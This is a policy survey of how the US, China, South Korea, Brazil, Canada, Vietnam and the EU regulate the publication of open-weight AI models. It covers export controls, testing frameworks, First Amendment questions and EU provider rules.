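Congress has not passed a model-level law. Federal policy on open models consists of an executive order, a testing framework that the White House has not published, and several proposals. So far it leaves American developers free to publish weights, and most calls for restrictions concern Chinese models.

In 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on internet policy, to study AI models with widely available weights. In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting these models. It advised the government to collect evidence about their risks and be ready to act if those risks grew. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models.

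### The June order and the August framework

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models score high enough on a classified cyber benchmark to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer and officials can together choose "trusted partners", which get early access after a government review of up to 30 days so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

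The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Under the order, nothing in the section on testing authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. But this limits only what agencies can do under that section, and the government has other powers. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had improved their security. A company that declines a voluntary test may therefore worry about how officials will respond.

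The framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August exempts open models from government review. The government expects submissions only from makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Axios reported that during the review, the developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

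If an American company plans to sell access to a model through its own servers and the model scores above the benchmark, the government expects up to 30 days with it first. The framework doesn't apply if the company plans to publish the weights instead, although anyone could then copy the model and remove its safeguards. It is unclear what happens if the company sells access first and publishes the weights a month later.

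### Reasons for the exemption

The White House has not explained why it left open models out. Tech Brew suggests a safety review would achieve little because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards after downloading it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the decision similarly, arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them the same would create paperwork "without producing equal protection".

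This is a good reason not to spend much time testing an open model's safeguards, but the benchmark measures what a model can do. Testing an open model's capabilities matters most before release, because nobody can take the weights back afterwards. The trusted partners would also benefit at least as much from early access to an open model as from early access to a closed one. A bank or power company could use the 30 days to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had the same tool.

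The administration may also have had economic reasons. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese models. Mitchell reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet members the week before the briefing. Nvidia gains from the exemption because it publishes open-weight models and sells the chips that run them, but the meetings don't show that Huang asked for it.

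In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the former Biden adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian said that the exemption might give Chinese competitors a "boost" that the administration probably did not intend. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer replied, in effect, that a voluntary scheme could never have covered Kimi K3 or Qwen, since their developers have no reason to cooperate with the US government. Hoefer is right that Chinese developers would not take part, so removing the exemption would subject American open models to testing but not Chinese ones, which could also help Chinese developers.

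### What remains unpublished

The order requires the benchmark to be classified but doesn't require the framework to be secret, and officials have kept both from the public. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October and that it was unclear which models it covers. People at the briefings told Axios that the framework did not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Outsiders also don't know who the trusted partners are, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) says they may or may not include foreign governments.

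Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, agreed there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the text.

According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), secrecy is a particular problem for small open-source developers, most of whom were not at the preview. They cannot check what counts as an open model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, for example, fails the EU's test of openness, but the White House might still count an American model with the same licence as open. Developers also cannot tell how long the exemption will last. Officials have already discussed including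 open models, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities improved sharply. The order creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer probably couldn't hold the government to the exemption.

### The dispute over Chinese models

The exemption followed two weeks of argument about whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Reports emerged around 20 July that the administration was reviving plans for a ban. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against foreign developers that "stole" from American companies by distilling their models.

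The industry responded with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter dated 24 July. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter does not mention China directly. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give startups and researchers more computing power, and pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also want it to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

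The letter's 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, according to Nvidia's copy. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon. Microsoft's later list also includes SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

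Anthropic, which had released no open-weight models, said it opposed a ban on them. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replies that the company wants to ban "everything that makes them good". He especially criticizes the campaign against distillation. In June, Anthropic had told a Senate committee that Alibaba carried out the largest known distillation attack against it. Masnick sees distillation as a form of learning and points out that Anthropic itself built a library of pirated books and later paid a large settlement over it. He also argues that restrictions would lead developers in the rest of the world to build on Chinese models.

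Someone can oppose a ban on open models and still support conditions on their release, but some conditions would have the same effect as a ban. If the law required safeguards to survive fine-tuning, hardly any current open-weight model could comply. A requirement to test models before publication would be much easier to meet. Masnick's comparison with the pirated books shows that Anthropic's position is awkward, but it doesn't settle whether a competitor may use fake accounts to collect a model's outputs.

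The administration has several other tools for restricting Chinese models. Axios reports that in 2025 it considered letting American companies host the models only if those companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also weighed supply-chain restrictions and adding developers to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations subject to special trade controls. Listing a developer may do little about weights that are already public, since anyone can still download models from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the list.

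### The House report of November 2026

The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee investigated how American companies use these models. Their joint report of 20 November, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), draws on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also reports that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, would take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending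 figures are a poor measure of how common the models are.

The committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use but hard to track, and that no American alternative matched them on price and performance. They concluded that China promotes open weights to make other countries dependent, and that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress comes from American models. In the foreword, the two chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen think the models would be harder to replace, because people can rename them, adapt them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

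This comparison applies better to companies that have built complicated systems around a model than to those that can easily swap it for another. DoorDash said it could switch away from most of its Chinese models much faster. A company that already holds the weights can keep running them if the developer raises its prices or changes the licence for later versions. It would lose future improvements and might eventually have to replace a model with known security problems, but nobody could cut off its access overnight, as the provider of a closed model could.

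The recommendations fall under five headings:

- "Build the American Alternative"
- "Know What Is Running"
- "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses"
- "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction"
- "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies"

Under the first, the committees call for a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt. This would increase the number of open-weight models, even though the chairmen warn that people can cheaply strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese one. People can do the same to American models, so replacing Qwen with an American equivalent would reduce dependence on China but would not make open models harder to misuse. The report has no legal force, and Congress would have to pass laws to carry out some of its recommendations.

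### A safe harbour in exchange for weights

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), a Manhattan Institute paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a way to get American companies to publish more models. Leading AI companies want Congress to create a safe harbour that protects them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, only companies that give the public something in return would receive this protection.

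To qualify for antitrust protection, a company would have to commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. A company could keep its best model closed and publish a weaker one. Companies that didn't want the protection would have none of these obligations.

The release schedule matters because American companies now publish open models irregularly. Developers cannot plan around the next one, so they start with Qwen or DeepSeek instead. Once a model's weights are public, many hosting companies can offer it, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing power.

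The EU's exemption relieves developers of paperwork when they publish a model. The Manhattan Institute's proposal offers closed developers antitrust protection, which is probably worth much more to them, and unlike the EU exemption, it requires a risk evaluation. Its success would depend on details that Congress would have to settle. Evaluators who tested a model only with its safeguards in place could approve one that became dangerous after an hour of fine-tuning. If the evaluators were too strict, a company could keep its antitrust protection for years while every model it submitted failed. Congress would also need to define "capable", or companies could meet the schedule with models that nobody wanted.

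### Bills before Congress

Bills in Congress take different approaches to open models. One would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Like the House committees' approach, it relies on persuasion and support for American competitors.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). With a civilian agency in charge, developers would be more likely to learn what any exemption for open models covered, though the move would not by itself decide whether open models should be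 exempt.

Other proposals have been much stricter. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay opposing them, says that Congress has repeatedly considered bipartisan plans under which only low-risk frontier models could get a licence for open release. It warns that such plans would make it a crime to upload, or even download, some open models. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned imports of AI technology from China. Critics feared that Americans could go to prison under it for downloading DeepSeek's weights. Congress did not pass the bill.

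### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

A law that requires a licence to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before publication. No appeals court appears to have decided whether weights are speech, so both sides rely on older cases about computer code.

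In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to post the source code of an encryption program online, and the rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadlines or adequate court review. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

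In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code but said that courts must also consider what the code does. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted the program's function.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights differ from source code because people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech"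 because they are made from human expression and built to model it.

The argument from human expression seems weak, because a developer usually isn't trying to communicate what the training texts say. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that ChatGPT's answers are hard to describe as messages from one person to another, since it may name a favourite Beatle whom everyone at OpenAI would reject. A better argument is that researchers publish weights to share a scientific result, and other researchers learn from studying them. But this covers only some releases, and a court could protect the research while allowing limits on what the model does when someone runs it.

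The answer would determine how much the government had to prove to defend a licensing law:

| How a court sees the publication of weights | What the government must show | Prospects for a licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| Not speech | A rational reason for the law | Good |
| Speech, but the law targets what the model does | An important interest, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary | Reasonable if the law covers only models with demonstrated dangers |
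| Pure speech, and the law targets its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to protect it | Poor |

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether model weights are speech, but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the law did not protect it. For weights, Congress could set a published capability threshold and a deadline of, say, 30 days, after which the developer could publish unless the government had gone to court. These rules would place little burden on the government even if the courts later decided that weights were not speech.

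The White House's framework has none of these protections, but they are probably unnecessary while testing is voluntary and open models are exempt. If officials made the tests compulsory for open models and kept the criteria secret, the framework would have much the same faults the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules.

A ban on Chinese weights would raise the question of whether Americans have a First Amendment right to receive them. A Chinese company abroad has no First Amendment rights, but in 1965 the Supreme Court confirmed that Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. In January 2025, however, it upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States, mainly because the app could collect Americans' data for China. That reason is weaker for downloaded models because, as the House committees acknowledge, running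 one on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The government would therefore have to rely more on hidden flaws in the models or the dangers of depending on them.

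## Open-source provisions in China, South Korea, Brazil and other countries

Most of the open-weight models that worry US officials come from China. Chinese law imposes almost no duties on developers merely for publishing weights, but draft export controls from October 2026 would require a licence to release the strongest models. South Korea regulates very large AI systems whether or not they are open. Brazil's Congress is still working on its AI bill, and Canada's bill died before becoming law.

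### China regulates services to the public

China has no general AI law. It has narrower national rules on data privacy, recommendation algorithms and generated content (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024). The main one for language models is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 2 applies the measures to anyone who uses generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service.

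Article 22 treats models as "technology" and defines a provider as someone who uses that technology to provide services, including through a programming interface. A developer who only uploads weights supplies the technology but not a service, so the measures probably do not apply. The definition also covers services provided by "other means", which a regulator could try to stretch to include a download page, although such a page doesn't generate text or images for its visitors.

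If a laboratory in Hangzhou publishes the weights of a language model but runs no chatbot, it has no duties under the measures. If a company in Chengdu then downloads the weights and launches a homework helper for the public, that company is the provider and is legally responsible for the content. It must label generated images and video and handle complaints. If it discovers illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the fault, for example by retraining the model, and report the matter to the authorities. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company also needs a security assessment and must file details of its algorithm with the regulator.

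If the laboratory later opens its own chat app to the Chinese public, it also becomes a provider and must comply with Article 7, which requires lawful training data and respect for intellectual property. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all run public chatbots, so they gain little from the exclusion. The exclusion helps universities, small laboratories and companies that use a downloaded model only internally more.

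The measures can still affect a developer who only publishes weights, through the companies that use those weights. Providers must use foundation models "that have lawful sources" and explain where the training data came from if inspectors ask. The Chengdu company may not know what the laboratory trained its model on, so it has a reason to prefer a well-documented one. In 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a technical document telling providers who build on someone else's foundation model to use one already filed with the regulator. This was a serious obstacle to using foreign open-weight models, because their developers often offer no service in China and so have no reason to file.

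This approach avoids many of the problems that open models cause for model-level laws. A Chinese regulator can order the company that runs a service to fix a fault, and the company can comply because it controls its own servers. But the measures do not require anyone to test a model before its weights become public. Someone who runs the model at home to write malware may be breaking criminal law, but there is no service provider to detect the misuse.

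### Plans for a Chinese AI law

China's legislature included AI in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The Cybersecurity Law's new Article 20 requires the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethical governance and safety supervision. The article creates no detailed duties for developers of open or closed models.

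On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The announcement does not settle how the law would treat open models, but standards for the whole life cycle could cover training and release, and so apply to a developer who only publishes weights.

Scholars have proposed their own drafts. These have no legal force, but Chun and colleagues note that the central government relies on academics, companies and think tanks to work out the details of its AI rules. The best-known draft is the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, written by a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Under its second version, from April 2024, people who give away some of the code modules needed to develop AI, as free and open-source software, would not be liable if they publicly and clearly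 explained the modules' functions and security risks. People who give away AI itself on the same terms could have their liability reduced or waived only if they proved that they had a compliance system that met national standards and had taken suitable safety measures.

The scholars' draft would reduce or waive liability for developers who do the required safety work, which is potentially a much larger benefit than the EU's relief from paperwork. A volunteer who publishes a small model might not be able to afford a compliance system that meets national standards, while Alibaba certainly could. The compliance requirement could therefore favour large companies over the hobbyists whom people usually have in mind when they defend open source. The draft would also let courts or regulators choose between reducing liability and waiving it, so a developer could not know before release how much protection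 it would get.

The AI Safety Governance Framework from China's TC260, published in September 2024 and revised a year later, is official but not binding. It warns that a flaw in a foundation model can spread to models built on it. The revised framework gives more attention to the risks of open release but does not require a license for it.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The proposal, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. It excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published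 a final catalogue.

The numerical limits for large models come from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. As ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) relays it, the catalogue sets three:

- training compute above 10^26 FLOP
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten in the world

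The rules would also restrict the export of models trained on "important data", whatever their size, and ban the export of models trained on "core data". Chinese law uses these terms for data that matters to national security, the economy or the public interest. A small open model could therefore need a licence if, for example, its developer had fine-tuned it on detailed records of the power grid.

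No widely used open-weight model is known to have passed 10^26 FLOP, so the other two limits matter more for now. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would exceed the second limit if the ministries count all parameters. If they count only active parameters, no known open-weight model comes close to it. Because the third limit changes as other developers release better models, a developer could start training a model that needs no licence and find at release that it needs one, or the reverse. The post does not explain who would rank the models.

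#### How the exemption for public technology works

The exemption applies only to technology that is already public. Kimi K3's weights have been online since July 2026, so the model should be outside the controls even if it is large enough to be covered. A successor of the same size would be covered until its own weights were public. Publishing them for the first time would probably count as an export, because people abroad could download them.

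The draft offers a simpler procedure for that first release. A spokesperson for the commerce ministry said developers who open-source AI technology would receive automatic licences and could in practice export it as soon as they had reported. The same treatment would apply to companies that run their own computing centres abroad, do joint research there or help set international standards.

Automatic licensing probably does not help with banned technologies, because exporters can get licences only for restricted ones. Of the 40 technologies, the ministries would ban 14, including AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it, and restrict 26, including AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities. Many strong coding models can do both to some extent. The ministry says it has given most of the listed technologies specific technical limits, which should help developers tell a general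 coding model from a listed hacking tool, but exporters have to make that judgement themselves.

China's draft is stricter with open releases than with services that keep a model's weights private, the reverse of the White House's August framework. The ministry does not count it as an export when a company lets foreigners use a restricted model through a programming interface, an app, a website or an online subscription. Installing the same model on a foreign customer's servers is an export, though it may qualify for an automatic licence if the company uses its own cloud abroad.

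#### What developers must do now

A temporary registration duty has applied since the day of the announcement and will last until the final catalogue takes effect. Exporters must register before they send a listed technology abroad, even if they had already begun the transfer. They must do so when they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad
- license it for use abroad
- come under the ownership or control of a foreign party
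- fall into another situation that the ministry specifies

An open licence lets people everywhere use a model, so publishing the weights of a listed model looks like licensing it for use abroad. However, the registration form is better suited to ordinary sales. It covers the technology's recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price, but a developer who uploads weights to a public site has no particular recipient in mind and charges nothing.

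DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to the Yuyuan Tantian post. This wording suggests that registration works more like permission than notification, although the announcement requires only that exporters register. Neither company immediately replied to questions from Reuters about the post.

It is unclear how strictly China will apply the controls. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that it wants to encourage open source. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing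 is not stopping models from leaving the country for now but is making clear that it can.

That seems right, because the legal change is larger than its immediate effect. Once the strongest models need a licence, officials can slow releases without a new law by no longer granting every licence automatically. Companies abroad that already have a Chinese model would keep it but might not get the next one.

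### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32, its nearest equivalent to a model-level rule, applies to AI systems whose training compute reaches a threshold set by presidential decree. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the same as in California. Under the decree, a system is covered only if it also uses the most advanced technology and its risks could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

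A business responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also monitor safety incidents, be ready to respond to them, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on how it has met these duties. The Act neither defines openness nor exempts open models, so publishing weights under an MIT licence neither exempts a developer from Article 32 nor adds to its duties. At that threshold, the article probably doesn't apply to any widely used open-weight model.

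Two definitions in the Act might still help some open developers. Its duties apply to people and organisations doing business related to AI, which probably excludes a student who uploads a model as a hobby. The EU's commercial-activity test has a similar effect. Article 32 refers to AI "systems", so a company that publishes only weights could argue that it has not supplied one. This argument is weaker than in the EU, because the South Korean Act has no separate chapter on models, and its compute threshold would make little sense if a developer could avoid it by leaving out the user interface.

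The Act sets further duties for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, lending and health care. These also apply regardless of the licence, as the EU's high-risk duties do.

Foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea if their revenue or number of Korean users is large enough. The EU waives its equivalent duty for a qualifying open model, however popular the model is. The Korean user threshold is based on daily users of a company's services, so people who run downloaded weights on their own machines would probably not count. A foreign developer that publishes weights, earns little and offers no service in South Korea should not need a representative there.

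The maximum administrative fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer has more reason to worry about being publicly ordered to correct its conduct than about the fine.

### Brazil's Bill 2338/2023

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Brazil's AI bill in 2023. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

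The bill resembles the EU AI Act more closely than South Korea's law does. It sorts systems by risk and sets special duties for general-purpose and generative AI, with heavier duties for systems that pose "systemic risk". A version that circulated in the Senate in 2024 excluded free and open standards and formats from its scope, unless the system was high-risk. This exception works like Article 2(12) of the EU Act.

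The phrase "standards and formats" fits AI models poorly. It normally describes things like file types, which anyone can implement without paying a licence fee. A language model's weights can be in an open format even if the licence forbids commercial use. Read literally, the clause could cover a restrictively licensed model because of its file type. A judge who considered the clause's purpose would probably ask whether people may use and change the model freely. If the Chamber wants to protect open models, it should name the weights and the rights a licence must grant, as the EU Act does.

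Brazil's bill would also create duties when people use AI to make decisions about others. An exemption for open models would make little difference to a bank that uses an open model to refuse loans, because the system would still be high-risk. The exemption would matter more to developers who publish a model without choosing a use for it.

The final wording may be quite different. On 9 June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because deputies were still writing their text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Chamber does not appear to have voted since.

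*Brazil's AI Act*, by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, gives two reasons for further delay. First, only the executive may propose new administrative bodies, so the government had to send a separate bill in December 2025 to create the system of regulators that would enforce the law. Congress must combine the two bills before or during the Chamber's vote. Second, if the deputies make significant changes, the Senate must vote again. Developers currently have no duties under the bill and no exemption to rely on.

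### Canada, Vietnam and countries with little to exempt

Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. The bill would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems and contained no open-source exemption. However, the government wrote in a March 2023 companion document that publishing a model as open-source software would not count as making a system available for use. It reasoned that researchers often publish models that others then build into systems, and that a model alone is not a complete AI system. Anyone who published a complete, working high-impact system would still have had the usual duties, even if access was open to all.

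This would have protected open-weight developers more fully than the EU's exemption does, since they would have had no copyright or training-data duties under the Act. It would also have depended on a distinction that is hard to draw for language models, since free programs can turn a file of weights into a working chatbot within minutes. The distinction became more important in November 2023, when the responsible minister proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems. The bill died when the prime minister suspended the session in January 2025, before Parliament had settled the issue.

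Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025, took effect on 1 March 2026. It classifies AI systems as high, medium or low risk and places duties on their developers, suppliers and users. The law supports open-source development as a matter of policy but does not seem to exempt developers of open models from any duty.

Japan, India and the UK have no exemption for open models because they put few binding duties on model developers. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use and contains no penalties. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) covers mainly statements of principle and guidelines for business from Japan. India issued voluntary guidelines in November 2025 and otherwise relies on existing law. The UK also leaves AI mostly to its existing regulators, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

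### How the provisions compare

None of these countries has adopted the EU's main test for open models. Brazil follows the EU's wording most closely in its terms "general-purpose" and "systemic risk", and the 2024 version of its open-source clause has the same structure as Article 2(12). The Chinese scholars' draft also uses the term "free and open-source" AI but attaches different conditions. South Korea focuses on high-risk uses, as the EU does, but has not borrowed any of the EU's open-source provisions.

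| Text and status in December 2026 | Scope | Test of openness | Exceptions for high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures (in force) | Services offered to the mainland public | None; publishing weights alone is probably outside | Extra duties for services that could influence public opinion |
| China, export controls (draft; registration in force) | Transfer abroad of listed AI technology | Already public, or about to become open source | Automatic licences probably unavailable for banned technology |
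| China, Model AI Law (scholars' proposal) | AI in general | Free and open source | Relief for complete AI depends on safety measures |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force) | AI businesses; safety duties from 10^26 FLOP | None | None needed, since open models have no exemption |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 (before the Chamber) | AI systems, including general-purpose ones | Free and open standards and formats, in a 2024 version | High-risk systems lose the exemption |
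| Vietnam, AI law (in force) | AI systems in three risk classes | Apparently none | None needed, since open models seem to have no exemption |
| Canada, AI and Data Act (lapsed in January 2025) | High-impact AI systems | Open-source model that is not a complete system | Complete high-impact systems covered even if open |

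## Models released abroad: how far the laws reach

Most of the capable open-weight models come from China, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. A law that covered only domestic developers would miss most of them. The EU AI Act applies wherever the provider is based, but the authorities have little power to enforce it against a company with no office or customers in Europe. American states also face constitutional limits on how far their laws can reach. Export controls restrict what leaves a country rather than what enters it.

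### When an upload reaches the EU market

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers in other countries. The European Commission's guidelines include the example of a developer who uploads a model for the first time to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market". The developer, not the hosting site, is the provider. A laboratory in Beijing can therefore take on duties in the EU by putting weights on Hugging Face, even if it has never dealt with anyone in Europe.

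The words "on the Union market" are open to some interpretation. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the draft guidelines mentioned the EU market in only some examples, while the final version mentions it in all of them. Under EU product law, an online offer generally counts as being on the EU market only if it targets people in the EU, not merely because Europeans can open the website. A developer could argue that a download page only in Chinese does not target Europe, but this would be hard to argue for most popular models, which have English documentation and licences that grant rights worldwide. The Commission also lets developers keep a model out of the EU by clearly saying so, which suggests that it will treat a release without such a statement as including the EU.

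The release must also be part of a commercial activity. The guidelines refer to the Commission's Blue Guide, a general manual on EU product rules, which interprets this as supplying products in a business-related context. Relevant factors include how regularly someone supplies products and what they intend. Charities and hobbyists who supply products only occasionally are normally outside the rules, but a non-profit organisation can act commercially.

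A company that gives weights away to attract customers is probably acting commercially, even if none of those customers are in Europe.

Universities are harder to classify. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the open model Apertus with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. The telecoms company Swisscom, a partner in the project, offered the model to business customers. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the developers said they had taken the AI Act's transparency duties into account. This was sensible because a planned series of releases with a commercial partner looks more like business than a single upload after a research project. When several institutions develop a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider.

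An engineer in São Paulo who fine-tunes models and uploads them as a hobby should have no duties. If she starts using the uploads to attract paying clients, she may be acting commercially, even if the files and licence stay the same.

### Who is the provider when a European firm uses foreign weights

Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing industrial products. If Siemens uses a version that Alibaba has published for download without excluding the EU, Alibaba is the provider of the model. Siemens may be the provider of the AI system it builds with the model, but it does not have to write a copyright policy or training summary for Qwen.

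A foreign developer can also become a provider without supplying anyone in the EU directly. Suppose a Korean developer gives a model only to a customer in Singapore, who builds it into an app and sells the app in Germany. When the app is placed on the EU market, the Commission treats the model as placed there too, and the Korean developer as the model's provider.

A company that brings a system containing the model to the EU becomes the provider of the model as well as the system if the model's developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems intended for the EU.

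| What the foreign developer did | Provider of the model | Provider of the product sold in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Published the weights for download, including in the EU | The developer | The integrator |
| Supplied the model only outside the EU, without excluding the EU | The developer | The integrator |
| Clearly excluded the EU, including products intended for it | The integrator | The integrator |

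An integrator in the last row could hardly meet its duties, because it would have to summarise the training content and document the training of a model that another company made. It could not rely on the open-source exemption, since a licence that excludes the EU does not let everyone use the model. It might also infringe the developer's copyright, if copyright protects weights.

A court may reject the Commission's interpretation. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and the integrator has done neither. But a court might still accept the interpretation, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the model. The guidelines also leave a gap for models released by hobbyists. If the engineer in São Paulo has no duties because her release is not commercial, the guidelines do not explain who the provider is once a company in Milan sells a product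 built on her model.

### Meta's exclusion of European companies

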